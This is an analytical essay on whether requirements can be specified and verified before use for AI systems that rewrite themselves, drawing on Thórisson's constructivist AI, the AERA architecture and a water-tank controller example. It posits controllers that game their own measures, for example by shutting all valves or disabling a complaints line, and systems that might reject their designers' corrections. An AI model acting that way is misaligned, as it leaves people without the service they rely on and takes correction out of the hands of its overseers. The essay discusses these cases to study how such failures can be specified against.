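# Whether design-time requirements can be guaranteed for AI systems that build or modify themselves

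## Requirements, verification and two ways of building AI

A self-modifying AI system is one that, after people have started using it, changes its own program or builds its replacement. Engineering practice developed around machines that do neither. Engineers write down what a machine must do, check that it does so, and only then hand it over, and everyone who relies on the machine relies on that check. When a system rewrites itself, the program that runs next month may differ from the one the engineers checked, and it is not obvious how much of their work still applies. Two bodies of research that developed mostly separately bear on this problem. Research on dependable computing provides the terms for discussing requirements and checks. The idea of systems that write most of their own code belongs to a strand of AI research in which the Icelandic computer scientist Kristinn Thórisson has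 been a leading figure.

### Requirements and how engineers check them

A requirement states what a system must do or must never do, precisely enough for someone to check. In *How to Write a Good Requirement*, NASA reserves "shall" for requirements, "will" for facts and "should" for goals. It advises writers to state what the product must do but not how, attach tolerances to quantities, record their assumptions, and remove terms that nobody could verify, such as "safe", "robust", "flexible" and "adequate". People often describe what they want from an AI system in these terms, so someone has to translate them into verifiable requirements before the system can be checked.

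They translate the system's provided value, which is the benefit to users or other stakeholders for which someone builds it. NASA's *Stakeholder Expectations Definition* has designers return to the stakeholders repeatedly during this work, since a designer who misreads a requirement may build a good solution to a different problem.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines verification as checking whether a system adheres to given properties. Engineers can verify a system statically, without running it, by inspecting the code, proving theorems about it or exploring a model of its behaviour. They can also verify it dynamically, by running it on chosen inputs, though trying every possible input is generally impractical. After correcting a fault, they verify the system again to make sure the repair broke nothing else. Validation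 checks whether the requirements themselves are right for the people the system serves. *System Validation*, an entry in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, uses the word more broadly to mean gaining confidence that a system can do its intended job under specific operating conditions. In either sense, validation can catch mistakes that verification cannot. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system departs from its specification, and also when it follows a specification that described the job badly.

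Their term for the overall aim is dependability, the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". They define trust as accepted dependence, which people can accept without thinking or because they have no alternative, so the word "justifiably" is essential to the definition. Because they hold that no system is ever totally reliable or safe, they also offer a more practical definition, in which a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than its users can accept. One attribute of dependability is integrity, the absence of improper alterations to the system. Applying this attribute to a self-modifying system requires a criterion for telling proper alterations from improper ones.

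Design time is the period before use, when designers can still specify, change and check a system. Run time is the period of use, when the system acts and may change without them. Engineers do modify ordinary systems during use, and Avižienis and colleagues treat all such maintenance as repeated development. But they define maintenance as involving an outside agent, such as a repairman or a remote software update. A system that rewrites itself does development work during use without an outside agent, so the usual occasion for a check disappears unless the designers build one in.

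### What a guarantee rests on

A guarantee is a claim that a requirement will hold, together with the assumptions behind the claim and the degree of confidence in it. Three forms of guarantee differ in what supports them.

A proof deduces, from a description of the program and its surroundings, that no permitted run of the system violates the requirement. The deduction itself leaves no percentage of doubt, but Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, identifies two sources of doubt outside it. The checking tool must be sound, meaning that it never approves something that breaks the formal property. The formal property must also be faithful to what people meant by the requirement, and a sound checker does not help ensure this.

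A statistical bound comes from trials. Suppose a system violates its requirement with unknown probability *p* on each independent trial, and engineers run *n* trials without seeing a violation. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Values of *p* that would make the clean record less than 5 percent likely can be ruled out at 95 percent confidence, which leaves

*p* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

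If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, that supports the claim that it fails less than about once in a thousand trials. Supporting a claim of less than one in a million takes about three million. Tan stresses that such bounds hold only under stated sampling assumptions and for the configuration tested. A rewritten program is a new configuration, so strictly the count restarts at zero unless someone can argue that the old trials are still evidence about the new program.

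The remaining form is a reasoned expectation. Informed people judge from the design, the track record and experience with similar systems that the requirement will hold, but they can neither deduce this nor assign it a calibrated probability. Much of engineering relies on such judgement, but it is easy to get wrong. Tan cites an experiment in which explanations from an AI system made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not these were correct. He concludes that a recorded human approval gives authority to a result without making it correct.

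These forms can fairly be ranked, with proof at the top, when they address the same requirement under the same assumptions. Tan reasonably declines to put them all on a single scale, since a proof of a badly translated requirement can be worth less than an experienced engineer's opinion about the real one. His demonstration, a structural analysis of a wing spar (the main load-bearing beam of a wing), combined several forms. A design program written by an AI system passed all 23 automatic checks and entered the analysis on that basis. The computed stresses looked favourable, but the evidence that the simulation had settled on stable values fell short of what the plan required, so the stress criteria went to engineering judgement instead of counting as passed.

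### Constructionist and constructivist AI

How much engineers can check at design time depends on how much of the system exists by then. In constructionist AI, one side of Thórisson's distinction, people design and build the architecture and programs part by part. Thórisson first used the label for a method of his own. *Constructionist Design Methodology for Interactive Intelligences* (Thórisson, Benko and colleagues, 2004) describes this method, which is based on modules and partly inspired by LEGO bricks. A team first sets the project's goals, then writes example scenarios to settle its scope, then divides the required functions into five to ten modules and subdivides those. The team sorts the modules by whether they perceive, decide or act, reuses existing software where it can, and defines the messages that pass between them. Thórisson and his colleagues tried the method on Mirage, a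 virtual character who appears in the user's room through head-mounted glasses and talks about the objects in it. Since the messages fully define each module's inputs and outputs, an engineer can specify what each module should do and test it against that specification.

Thórisson has also used a vacuum-cleaning robot to illustrate the approach. The designer gives the robot a single goal, works out which features of rooms and floors matter, anticipates how these will vary between customers' homes, and defines the operations that let the robot clean acceptably well. Even if the robot uses machine learning, the designer still picks the inputs, outputs and training, so everything an engineer would want to check exists before the first robot ships.

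Thórisson thinks the method is limited by this same reliance on foresight. After using it for a decade, he reported in *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* (2009) that it could handle systems of millions of lines of code but improved on standard software practice only linearly at best. The interactions between modules became harder to understand as systems grew, and the architecture could not change beyond what its programmers had prescribed. He proposed replacing hand-crafting and top-down design with self-generated code and self-organizing architectures. In this approach, which he called constructivist AI, a system grows most of its own programs from a seed, a small initial set supplied by its designers. *A New Constructivist AI* (2012) repeated that manual construction yields brittle systems confined to narrow domains. His group later built AERA, an architecture meant to grow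 its programs from a seed.

The name "constructivist AI" alludes to Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who held that children construct their own knowledge. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, Thórisson called the link abstract and said that he emphasizes methodology. He had also written in 2009 that he was concerned with ways of developing AI systems, not with the particular architectures that result. So "constructivist" describes how a system is developed. In principle, either method could produce the same finished program, and the two cases would differ in what the designers could know about it beforehand.

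Thórisson predicts that only constructivist methods have a chance of producing general intelligence. His 2009 paper offers fairly little support for this. He discusses two systems in detail, both from his own research, and acknowledges that critics may object to generalizing from them. Large language models, which learn from huge bodies of text to produce text and code, have since handled a very wide range of tasks. This counts against the prediction, because engineers choose their architecture and training procedure in advance. The question of guaranteeing requirements arises whether or not the prediction is right, because some systems write programs their designers have never seen.

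### Self-programming and its levels

*Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012), an editorial for a journal issue on self-programming, defines the term exactly. The definition starts from a finite set *A* of actions that the system can execute. A program is a structure of such actions. Self-programming is a process, carried out by the system, that takes a set of actions and a goal and produces a program that the system expects to satisfy the goal. The designers supply the principles of this process at design time, and the system decides the details at run time from its experience.

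The authors distinguish three levels by how deeply the process reaches into the system:

- At level one, the system composes new programs out of the actions in *A* and nothing else.
- At level two, it also makes new primitive actions, so that *A* itself grows.
- At level three, it can also change the principles by which it does these things, which may mean replacing some or all of the programs its designers supplied.

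Level three is hard to reconcile with the definition. If the system can replace the principles, the designers have supplied only the starting ones, and checking those does not automatically cover their replacements. The paper does hold that the regress stops somewhere, because some program controls every change. It also acknowledges that more levels make a system more flexible but less stable and harder to analyse, and that a self-programming system without good guiding principles is worse off than an ordinary one because it has more ways to go wrong.

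They estimate that a successful constructivist system will contain several hundred times more code that it wrote itself than code its designers gave it, and they call this a logical necessity. They argue that a system cannot improve a basic function, such as how it acquires knowledge, without reprogramming the original code for that function. This implies that some of the original code must be replaced, but it doesn't support the figure of several hundred, which is best read as a guess about scale.

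The paper's definition excludes ordinary machine learning, on the ground that adjusting a program's parameters changes the system's behaviour but does not compose a program from actions. It also excludes automatic programming, where software turns a specification into code, because the specification already contains the full scope of what the code will do. It includes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards what to do in each situation, because it treats the resulting policy as a program. This makes the boundary unclear, since many present-day systems store such a policy in the parameters of a neural network.

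The editorial predates agents built on large language models, but one can classify them using its definition. Such an agent consists of a model plus ordinary code, often called a scaffold, that instructs the model and runs the commands it produces. An agent that writes a script from available commands and runs it is programming itself at level one. If it saves the script as a tool and later calls it as a single step, it has arguably reached level two, depending on whether one describes the system in terms of tools or the commands beneath them. An agent that edits its own scaffold, including the instructions that govern how it writes and tests scripts, is working at level three, even if the model's parameters never change. Further training of the model would mostly count as machine learning, which the definition excludes, but a change of parameters can break a requirement as thoroughly as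 a new program can.

### A water tank that controls itself

A small example makes the problem concrete. A controller manages a water tank. It shall keep the tank between 10 and 90 percent full, and it shall supply water on demand. Whatever the controller does, the level can change by at most 2 percentage points a second. If *L*(*t*) is the level in percent after *t* seconds, then at all times

10 ≤ *L*(*t*) ≤ 90, and |*L*(*t* + *s*) − *L*(*t*)| ≤ 2*s* for any interval of *s* seconds.

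The limits of 10 and 90 are a requirement, which a bad program could violate. The limit of 2 points a second is an assumed fact about the pumps and pipes, which no program can change. Supplying water "on demand" is not yet a requirement by NASA's standard, since it lacks a flow rate and a deadline. But it cannot be dropped, because a controller that shut every valve permanently might keep the level within its limits while the people connected to the tank went without water.

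The controller may also rewrite its own control program. At level one, it might combine the actions it was given, such as opening the inlet, closing it and reading the gauge, into a new schedule that fills the tank before the morning peak. At level two, it might add "top up to a chosen level" to its basic actions. At level three, it might replace the procedure by which it generates and evaluates schedules, including any test a new schedule must pass before it controls the valves. The engineers checked the first program at design time, but by the following year the controller may be running its fortieth, which no engineer has read.

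## The argument that value must be specified and verified before use

The households connected to the tank have no particular interest in whether an engineer or the controller itself wrote the program that is running today. They want water, and before they disconnect their old supply they want a good reason to expect it. Stated generally, this is an argument for holding all AI systems to one standard:

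1. People build an artefact to provide value to someone.
2. Before people can depend on the artefact, they need justified trust in it.
3. Justified trust needs a stated requirement, and evidence that the artefact meets it.
4. After release, nobody can count on the designers to correct the system in time.
5. None of this depends on who or what wrote the code.

The conclusion is that designers of constructivist systems must specify and verify provided value at design time, just as designers of constructionist systems must.

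This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Most of its parts come from Ricardo Sanz, a control engineer at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, and from constructivist researchers who have published with him.

### Where the premises come from

The first three premises draw on *Ontologies as Backbone of Cognitive Systems Engineering*, in which Sanz, Bermejo and colleagues hold that people build things to serve a purpose and that users expect a system to fulfil its mission as planned. Someone who asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for a nearby Spanish restaurant expects an answer, and expects the restaurant to be close and to be Spanish, not Mexican. Even a casual request thus contains several checkable requirements. Sanz and colleagues call the precise statement of goals and operational requirements "almost a dogma" of systems engineering. They think AI projects badly need it because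 without it they shift between doing a job, imitating humans and exploring what is possible. They accept imitating humans as a legitimate mission, but only if someone states it precisely and supplies an objective test of human-likeness, which nobody has. They also hold that trust relies on dependability.

In *A Principled Approach for Systematic Mind Engineering* (2008), Sanz, Gómez and colleagues argued that exploratory programming cannot scale up to systems with human-level abilities, so builders must move from craft to requirements-driven engineering. Their stated aim was certifiable construction.

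Even the constructivist paper *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson, Sanz and colleagues, 2013) starts from the same position. It describes engineering as fitting together a system, an environment and a mission to meet a predefined set of requirements. An autonomous system, "to be of any value", must stay within its mission, which sets both its goals and its constraints. The paper also requires the system to operate for its whole mission without intervention from its designers after it leaves the lab, which is very nearly the fourth premise. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) goes further and defines general intelligence itself as "work on command", basing the definition on business needs.

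The fifth premise has the least support in these texts. Nivel and colleagues describe systems that write their own code in terms of missions and requirements. But they observe that current engineering methods assume human authors, which suggests that who writes the code matters to the methods, if not to the goal.

The first two premises need only small changes. Researchers build some systems purely to learn from them, and Sanz and colleagues exclude these by referring to systems deployed for a specific purpose. It also matters who benefits. A controller that cuts off late payers might serve the tank's owner well. And since the old system builds its successor, it is less clear that the successor reflects anyone's purpose, though the people who rely on it still need the benefit. The second premise concerns when people are right to depend on a system, which varies with the stakes. A household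 that keeps its old well can sensibly try an unproven controller and learn from experience whether to trust it.

### People trusted without a specification

People trust one another without written specifications, which is an obvious counterexample to the claim that justified trust needs a stated requirement. Thórisson gave a good example in his interview with Muehlhauser. If you have known your grandmother all your life, you can be fairly confident that she will never rob a bank, and that even as a robber she would try to avoid needless injuries. You base this prediction on what you know about humans in general and on her own history. Thórisson used the example to argue that software able to model itself will become predictable in a similar way, but it also works as an objection because the prediction doesn't depend on a specification.

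The evidence that a grandmother will not commit robbery is unusually good, though. It includes decades of her own conduct and the record of billions of other people with the same kind of brain, and she changes slowly. A controller running its fortieth program has a short record and few similar systems to compare it with, and each rewrite makes its record less relevant. The law against robbery also states precisely what she is predicted not to do. Nobody has written a complete description of a good grandmother, and her family can trust her with their savings without one, but they would not let her direct aircraft on the same basis.

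*Requirements for General Intelligence* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2018) describes how air traffic control establishes trust in its controllers through regulation, certification, regular evaluations, retraining courses, limits on working hours and automatic measurement of response times. Controllers also watch each other at work and can spot unusual behaviour before it causes harm. Bieger and Thórisson note that even a system that statistically outperforms humans may not be put into service, because nobody can be sure that it won't fail in unpredictable ways. They argue that the design of general AI should begin with a requirements analysis, so a founder of the constructivist approach has publicly supported stating requirements first.

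The objection still has some force, because none of these measures fully specifies good air traffic control. Examiners check what they can state, and colleagues catch much of the rest. Justified trust can therefore rest on an incomplete requirement plus continuing observation, so the premise is too strong as it stands. A weaker version still holds: before use, designers must state and check requirements covering any failure that nobody could catch and reverse later. How much this leaves to supervision depends on how quickly a supervisor could act.

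### Why value is hard to specify

Even the weaker version is hard to satisfy if what must be specified is value to people. Sifakis, a computer scientist known for his work on automatic verification, states the third premise as a basic principle of knowledge, that anyone who claims a system has a property must back the claim with a rigorous method of validation. He then uses the principle against talk of aligning AI with human values because, he says, nobody understands how human will arises or how people make decisions based on values. If both points are right, the standard is correct but nobody can yet meet it for the broadest kinds of value.

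Specifying and verifying value before use is difficult for narrower AI systems too. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) identifies the big engineering challenge in this area as linking the verification of design documents and models to the broader needs of stakeholders, especially regulators. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) is part of research that tries to narrow this gap through requirements engineering.

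*Can Machines Design?* (2018) puts the problem formally for a hypothetical machine that designs other systems and improves itself. Let Φ be the set of requirements. If Φ belongs to the machine's environment, the machine receives only a reward *r*(*t*) at each time *t*, and it tries to maximize the expected sum of its future rewards,

E[ Σ *r*(τ) ], summed from the present to the end of its life.

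If the requirements, Φ, are outside the machine, it learns how well its designs score without having the requirements themselves. If Φ is inside the machine, it can check each design against Φ directly. But an internal Φ is only an expectation about what the environment requires from the design, and it still needs validation. The machine could verify its own successors against Φ at any time, but this would not establish whether Φ describes what people need.

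Two further objections concern the timing of specification. Mario Trapp, in Fraunhofer's *The Story of Resilience, Part 3*, says that at design time, engineers of self-adaptive systems cannot predict a system's context and lack some of the data they need. *Conceptive Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that specifying in advance has a drawback. On expensive projects such as the Curiosity Mars rover, reliability outranks most other criteria, and builders rarely want a system that surprises them. The paper holds that this preference kept AI research on fixed, predefined tasks and away from systems that could create new tasks for themselves. If much of a system's value lies in doing what its designers did not think of, a specification could exclude the behavior they wanted.

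### Specifying outcomes instead of behaviour

Both of these objections are strong against a specification of behaviour, which says what the system shall do in each situation. They are weaker against a specification of outcomes, which says what must come about and leaves the means open. To make this exact, let *W* be the set of surroundings that the designers assume the system may meet (for the tank, patterns of demand and faults in the pumps). Let *h*(π, *w*) be the history that results when program π runs in surroundings *w*. An outcome requirement is a set *R* of acceptable histories, and π meets it if

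*h*(π, *w*) belongs to *R* for every *w* in *W*.

Many different programs can satisfy this condition. The tank's limits of 10 and 90 percent are an outcome requirement, since they do not specify which valve to open or when. A controller can stay within these limits using schedules that surprise its designers.

The argument needs only the outcome reading. Under the behavioural reading, it would rule out constructivist AI by definition, because a self-programming system decides the details of its programs at run time. Nivel and colleagues expect their system to act differently when the same situation recurs, because it will have learned something in between, and they restrict their architecture to missions that do not require strict determinism. An outcome requirement permits this variation.

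This approach has a drawback, which lies mostly in *W*. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that engineers define the correctness of traditional software relative to a fixed and known model of the machine, whereas AI systems operate in environments that their designers only partly know. *W* is therefore partly a guess, and the guarantee does not cover events outside it. Trapp's objection still applies to the assumptions, even if designers can avoid it in the requirement.

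The designers of a system meant for any task cannot list its outcomes, because they don't know what the tasks will be. Nivel and colleagues aim to build machines of this kind, which learn several tasks when neither the tasks nor the environments are known in advance. Designers can still state constraints that hold across all tasks, and they can specify how the system must take on a task, for example by carrying out what the user asks within those constraints. But no one can check whether it has done so until a user makes a request. For such systems, the argument supports a design-time standard for the constraints and the handling of requests, but it can't support one for the particular benefit of each future task.

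Outcomes also need careful wording for a technical reason. Thórisson and colleagues note that finding a program that achieves given goals is generally an ill-posed problem, meaning here that the goals do not single out one solution. This is harmless if users would accept any program that meets the stated goals, but if the goals omit something users care about, the search may end on a program that omits it too.

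### A safe controller that nobody wants

The tank illustrates such an omission. Suppose a rewritten controller fills the tank to 50 percent, then shuts every valve and refuses all further demand, leaving the households without water. The level never changes, so an engineer could prove in one line that it stays within the limits. If the designers had told the controller to prefer programs with a large safety margin, this one would be the best possible, since a level of 50 percent is 40 points from both limits.

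A proof of safety thus does not satisfy the argument's conclusion, which is about the value provided. The designers need a second requirement, such as that the controller shall deliver up to 10 litres a minute to each household within 5 seconds of a tap being opened. The requirement needs a deadline because, if it were only that water arrives eventually, no amount of waiting could show that the controller had failed. Thórisson and colleagues make the practical point that a late solution may be as useless as a wrong one.

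Once the designers add this requirement, it can conflict with the first. Suppose demand drains the tank faster than the inlet can refill it, by *e* percentage points a second. Even if the tank starts at 90 percent, it reaches 10 percent after

80 / *e* seconds.

With *e* = 0.02 that is 4,000 seconds, a little over an hour. After that, any control program must either break the lower limit or refuse to supply water. So the designers must either assume a cap on demand and include it in *W*, or state which requirement the controller may violate.

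In the design by Nivel and colleagues, the mission can carry several priorities, and the system may postpone or discard some of its primary objectives when resources are scarce. This is sensible, but a controller that may postpone supply during scarcity, and that also judges when resources are scarce, could end up with its valves shut and a record of full compliance. To prevent this, the designers would have to specify the test for scarcity as well. Much of the difficulty of specifying value lies in anticipating such repairs, each of which is easy once someone has thought of it.

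### Whether specifications will get easier to write

*Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy* offers a more hopeful view. The essay appears to be the work of Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT who writes the blog *Structure and Guarantees*. It starts from the common view in software engineering that finding out what users want takes more time than anything else. Users with a vague purpose have trouble explaining it in detail, and many don't know what is feasible at what cost. The essay argues that programs are easier to understand as users, because a program must already have an unambiguous meaning for a computer to run it. It predicts that as AI systems spread, more requests for new software will come from other programs, which can supply the relevant parts of their own specifications.

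The essay's example is a function that raises a number *x* to any power *n*. An AI system detects that *n* is 13 in half of the calls to the function, so it produces a special version that computes *x*², *x*³, *x*⁶, *x*¹² and finally *x*¹³, with five multiplications and no tests on *n*. For every *x*, the new program must give the same result as the old program with *n* = 13, a requirement that can be specified without interviewing anyone.

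The claim is convincing for successors of this sort, but it applies less well to the tank. If the fortieth controller must do exactly what the first one did, it can run faster but cannot manage water any better. To manage water better, it must satisfy a statement of what "better" means, which someone must first have written for the households. If the first specification omitted the supply requirement, every descendant would inherit that omission and still pass verification.

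The essay concedes most of this argument. It expects clusters of AI systems that deal only with each other, connected to people through a few gatekeepers, and it holds that requirements become easy inside the clusters. But the argument is about value where the systems meet people, and the essay doesn't claim that requirements become easier there. It says that writing a specification for the whole collection of AI systems, so that they develop in ways compatible with human goals and values, remains "at least as hard as usual". It also admits that deep learning produces programs with little apparent structure, which makes it difficult to work out what they "want".

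### Whether designers can correct a system after release

Software developers generally answer demands for complete requirements up front by saying that they tried this and gave it up. Under the older "waterfall" model, teams wrote many rounds of requirements before they programmed anything. Agile methods replaced it in much of the industry because even experts could not list every relevant scenario, and users gave better feedback on a working program. Developers also correct products already in use. If releasing early and fixing problems later works well for other software, it is not obvious why AI should be different.

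Iteration works, however, because each release gets its own check before people rely on it, and a system that rewrites itself need not wait for one. Speed matters as well. If the tank is at level *L*, a bad program needs at least

min(*L* − 10, 90 − *L*) / 2 seconds

to break a limit. From 50 percent that is 20 seconds, and from 80 percent it is 5. No engineer could receive an alarm, read a program they have never seen and replace it in 20 seconds.

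Diagnosis may fail even when there is more time. Convergent Science Network's *Riccardo Sanz on machine consciousness and control engineering* summarizes an interview in which Sanz says that controllers can become so complex that they fail in ways no human operator can diagnose. The summary cites national electrical grids and flight control systems as examples that people already cannot understand while they are failing. Sanz's group responded by moving responsibility for adaptivity from engineers at design time to the system at run time, as Hernandez (2013) describes it in a thesis from the group's research project. The kind of system that Nivel and colleagues want to build presents a further obstacle, because no outside operator can directly control it. It accepts only indirect instruction, which it evaluates in light of its own knowledge, as a person would, so it might not accept a correction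 from its designers.

But these are facts about particular designs, and designers can choose differently. They can still correct an AI system that waits for a person to approve each change it proposes to its own code, or a controller whose program stays frozen between weekly reviews. Under weekly review, engineers could let the controller discover by trial which schedule wears out the pumps least, because wear is slow and they can replace a pump. They could not let it learn by trial how to prevent flooding. The premise that correction will come too late therefore holds for failures that are fast, irreversible or impossible to diagnose, and for any system that its designers intend to leave alone. In other cases, designers can leave much of the specification until the system is in use.

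### Whether it matters who wrote the code

The last premise claims that neither the requirement nor the evidence depends on the code's author. This seems right for the requirement, since the households need the same water at the same pressure whoever wrote the code. As it stands, the claim is false for the evidence. When a person writes a program, other people can read it, question the author and compare the code with the design. Nobody reads the controller's fortieth program before it runs, so the evidence that reading would provide is missing.

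According to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, designers who lack knowledge of the environment have a motive to use learning, which makes verification harder. The available theory gives "probably approximately correct" bounds, under which the learned result has a small error with high probability, but mostly for settings where the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source. A controller that alters the water level also alters the data it learns from next, so it falls outside those settings. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported that there was not yet a systematic understanding of what designers of AI-based systems can achieve at design time, or of how their design-time work should fit with techniques used at run time.

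Thórisson answers that human authorship was never such good evidence. In the interview he argued that large hand-written systems inevitably contain mistakes, many of which show up only when a particular state of the system coincides with a particular state of its environment. Only testing every combination would make us sure of such a system, and there are too many to test. For example, if 30 two-valued settings describe the system and another 30 describe its environment, testing all 2⁶⁰ combinations at a million per second would take about 36,500 years. He may well be right that people overrate the inspection of hand-written code, but this lowers confidence in human programs without raising it in self-written ones. His further claim, that systems which model themselves become more predictable, needs separate evidence.

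A better reply is to replace inspection with proof checking, which works no matter who wrote the program. Martin Kleppmann, in *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, expects language models to become able to write proofs of correctness without human help, and argues that people could then use AI-written code confidently without looking at it. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, proposes requiring AI agents to supply a formal proof that a planned action is safe before they receive permission to carry it out. Such a proof may be hard to produce but is simple to check, like the security features of a banknote. The Java platform already does something comparable when it verifies compiled code before running it. For any property that someone has formalized, the outcome of a proof check is the same whether a person, a language model or the controller itself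 wrote the program.

The loss remains for everything else. An engineer reading the new schedule might notice that it never opens the valve to the northern district, even though no requirement mentions districts. Inspection catches gaps in the requirements as well as faults in the code, but a proof checker catches only faults in the code, so designers who stop reading the code need a more complete specification than those who keep reading it. They also need evidence about programs that do not exist at design time, and they can get it only from the seed and the process by which the system writes and accepts new programs.

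## Building from a seed: what the constructivist approach fixes in advance

AERA, the architecture that Thórisson's group built to grow its own programs from a seed, is a fairly detailed example of such a process. Nivel and colleagues designed it to control machinery such as robots, power grids and cars, so controlling a water tank is within its intended use. The name stands for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. Parts of the system produce further parts (autocatalytic), its behaviour comes from its own operation and goals rather than from an operator (endogenous), and it can examine its own structure (reflective).

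### From seed to working program

An AERA system has a memory and an executive. The executive is fixed software that runs everything else. The memory holds observations, goals, predictions and small programs called models. At first, the memory contains only the seed. A deployed system may have thousands of models.

The seed includes drives, which are top-level goals or constraints that a programmer supplies. A drive often describes something that no sensor can detect, such as "keep operating successfully". Programmers therefore write a few top-level models by hand, each linking a drive to something observable, such as a reward from the owner. If the water controller were an AERA system, one drive might be that the households have water. A programmer might write a top-level model in which this drive is achieved whenever a meter shows 10 litres a minute within 5 seconds after someone opens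 a tap.

Designers specify the provided value in this link between drive and observation, and the system would have trouble discovering a mistake there. Suppose they had instead counted a day without complaints as a success. A controller that disabled the complaints line would then do well by its own measure, and its later experience would confirm that the method worked.

A model pairs two patterns and represents the first as causing the second, for example that opening the inlet for ten seconds raises the level by 5 points. The executive uses the same models for prediction and planning by running them in either direction. When a sensor reports an open inlet, it predicts that the level will rise. When the goal is a higher level, it derives the sub-goal of opening the inlet, then further sub-goals until it reaches a command that a device can carry out. AERA has no separate component for planning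 or learning.

Before acting on a sub-goal, the system simulates the consequences for as long as time allows. It commits to the sub-goal if it predicts that none of the goals it has already adopted will fail. If it predicts a conflict between two goals, it chooses the one with the greater expected value.

Learning starts when a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly. The system searches its recent inputs for an earlier event and builds a new model with that event as the cause. Nivel and colleagues say this is much closer to guessing than to proving. Their example is a system learning which buses go to Reykjavik University. Two yellow buses on line 19, with different licence plates, turn out to go there. The system then creates a version of its model that leaves the plate open. If the plate is irrelevant, this version will eventually replace the ones tied to particular plates.

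The system decides which models survive by scoring them. If a model has made *n* predictions and *s* of them were correct, then

reliability = *s* / (*n* + 1).

A model with two successes in two attempts scores 2/3, and one with 19 in 19 scores 0.95. When a model's score falls below a threshold, the model keeps making predictions, but they no longer influence anything. Its score can then recover, or fall below a second threshold, at which point the system deletes the model. The score is useful for choosing between models, but it is not a statistical bound. After 19 independent trials without a failure, the method for clean records only rules out failure rates above about 15 percent at 95 percent confidence.

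An AERA system doesn't have time to process everything, so it assigns each job a priority. A job is one program working on one input, and its priority depends on how urgent the input is, how likely it is to be true and how much the program contributes to current goals. The likelihood of a prediction is the product of the reliabilities of all the models in the chain behind it, so a chain of five models, each with a reliability of 0.95, gives a likelihood of about 0.77. Low-priority jobs wait, and the system may eventually discard them.

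### Two kinds of closure

Nivel and colleagues require an autonomous system to be both operationally and semantically closed. Operational closure means that the system maintains its own parts, adding some models and dropping others as a side effect of its normal work. Semantic closure means that it controls this reorganization for a purpose, which requires the ability to analyse its own structure. A program that rewrote itself at random would have only operational closure.

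Semantic closure is supposed to make up for the lack of an outside maintainer by requiring that any change the system makes to itself serve its drives. How well this works depends on the drives and on whatever keeps the system from altering them.

### What the system may not rewrite

The architecture's designers describe its autonomy as bounded. Several things stay fixed while the system runs:

- The mission, which contains the requirements the system has to meet and the constraints it has to respect.
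- The management of motivations. A system that could rewrite this might overstep its designers' constraints. The drives and the top-level models together make up the motivation, so the protection should cover both.
- The executive, including the algorithms that schedule jobs, monitor predictions and extract patterns from experience.
- The form of the equations inside a model. In the 2013 version these are linear functions that follow templates in the executive.

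Keeping the mission's text unchanged gives only limited protection, because the system can still change how much the mission influences its behaviour. It may lower the priority of some drives to postpone objectives when resources run short, and it can adjust the thresholds that determine which models stay active.

Constraints are also less firm than the word implies. AERA treats a constraint as a kind of drive and settles conflicts between goals by expected value, which is urgency multiplied by likelihood. The formula doesn't account for how much damage a failure would do. As described, it could let an urgent request for water outrank the 10 percent limit on the tank. Designers could counteract this with the likelihood value they assign to each drive, but only if they foresaw the conflict. Protected goals may also change meaning as the system's models change.

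### Best effort instead of a promise

Nivel and colleagues restrict AERA to missions that do not require rigorous determinism. They also assume that its knowledge and resources are always insufficient, and conclude that it should be expected to make its best effort, but not to behave optimally. They still expect it to achieve its goals consistently and within its constraints at the level of whole tasks. But this is a prediction about how learning will turn out, which they do not derive from the design.

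Engineers of ordinary real-time controllers prove in advance that every job will get processor time. AERA gives up this guarantee so that it can drop less valuable work when it is busy. A bad program can break one of the tank's limits within 20 seconds, and the job that would have detected the danger might still be waiting in the queue. AERA's behaviour also depends on timing. Job priorities change constantly, and the operating system can interrupt the threads that carry out the jobs, so two copies with the same seed and the same inputs could plausibly learn different things.

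Because an AERA system's executive does not change, an engineer could still try to verify at design time that it contains no operation by which a learned model can edit a drive. A proof would guarantee that property of the program, but the architecture alone supports at most a reasoned expectation that the system will meet the requirement "the controller shall keep the tank between 10 and 90 percent full".

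The design does leave room for firmer guarantees in the devices through which AERA acts. Its designers allow purpose-built devices wherever engineers can fully define the device's job and surroundings. Each device reports the command it carried out, which may be less than the system asked for. An inlet valve that closes by itself at 88 percent would fit. Engineers could verify the valve before release, and as long as it worked and water had no other way in, the upper limit would hold whatever the controller learned, though the valve would not ensure that anyone receives water.

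Nivel and colleagues also claim that AERA needs no shielding against destructive rewrites. A new model starts with a low score, so it hardly affects behaviour until evidence accumulates in its favour. The system removes an old model only after a bad result, and it then has several candidates to replace it. This is a reasonable defence against frequent, minor mistakes but a much weaker one against rare, serious ones. A model of demand that is right on 99 ordinary days will have a reliability of 0.99 when the first drought arrives, and the system will detect the fault only when the tank is empty. Nivel and colleagues concede that the rewrites would be useless if the environment were too deceptive or adversarial.

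### Learning to conduct an interview

The main evidence that AERA works comes from two experiments in which a prototype called S1 learned to conduct an interview by watching people do it. Two of the developers talked over a simulated video call, in which each saw the other as an animated figure at a desk with objects on it. Motion sensors and microphones sent their movements and speech to S1 in real time. Afterwards S1 took the place of one person and carried on the interview with the other.

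| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Asking someone to pick up and move blocks | Asking someone about recycling everyday objects |
| Objects | 5 | 6 |
| Language | A fixed set of sentence fragments | 100 words, with no grammar supplied |
| Time spent observing | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
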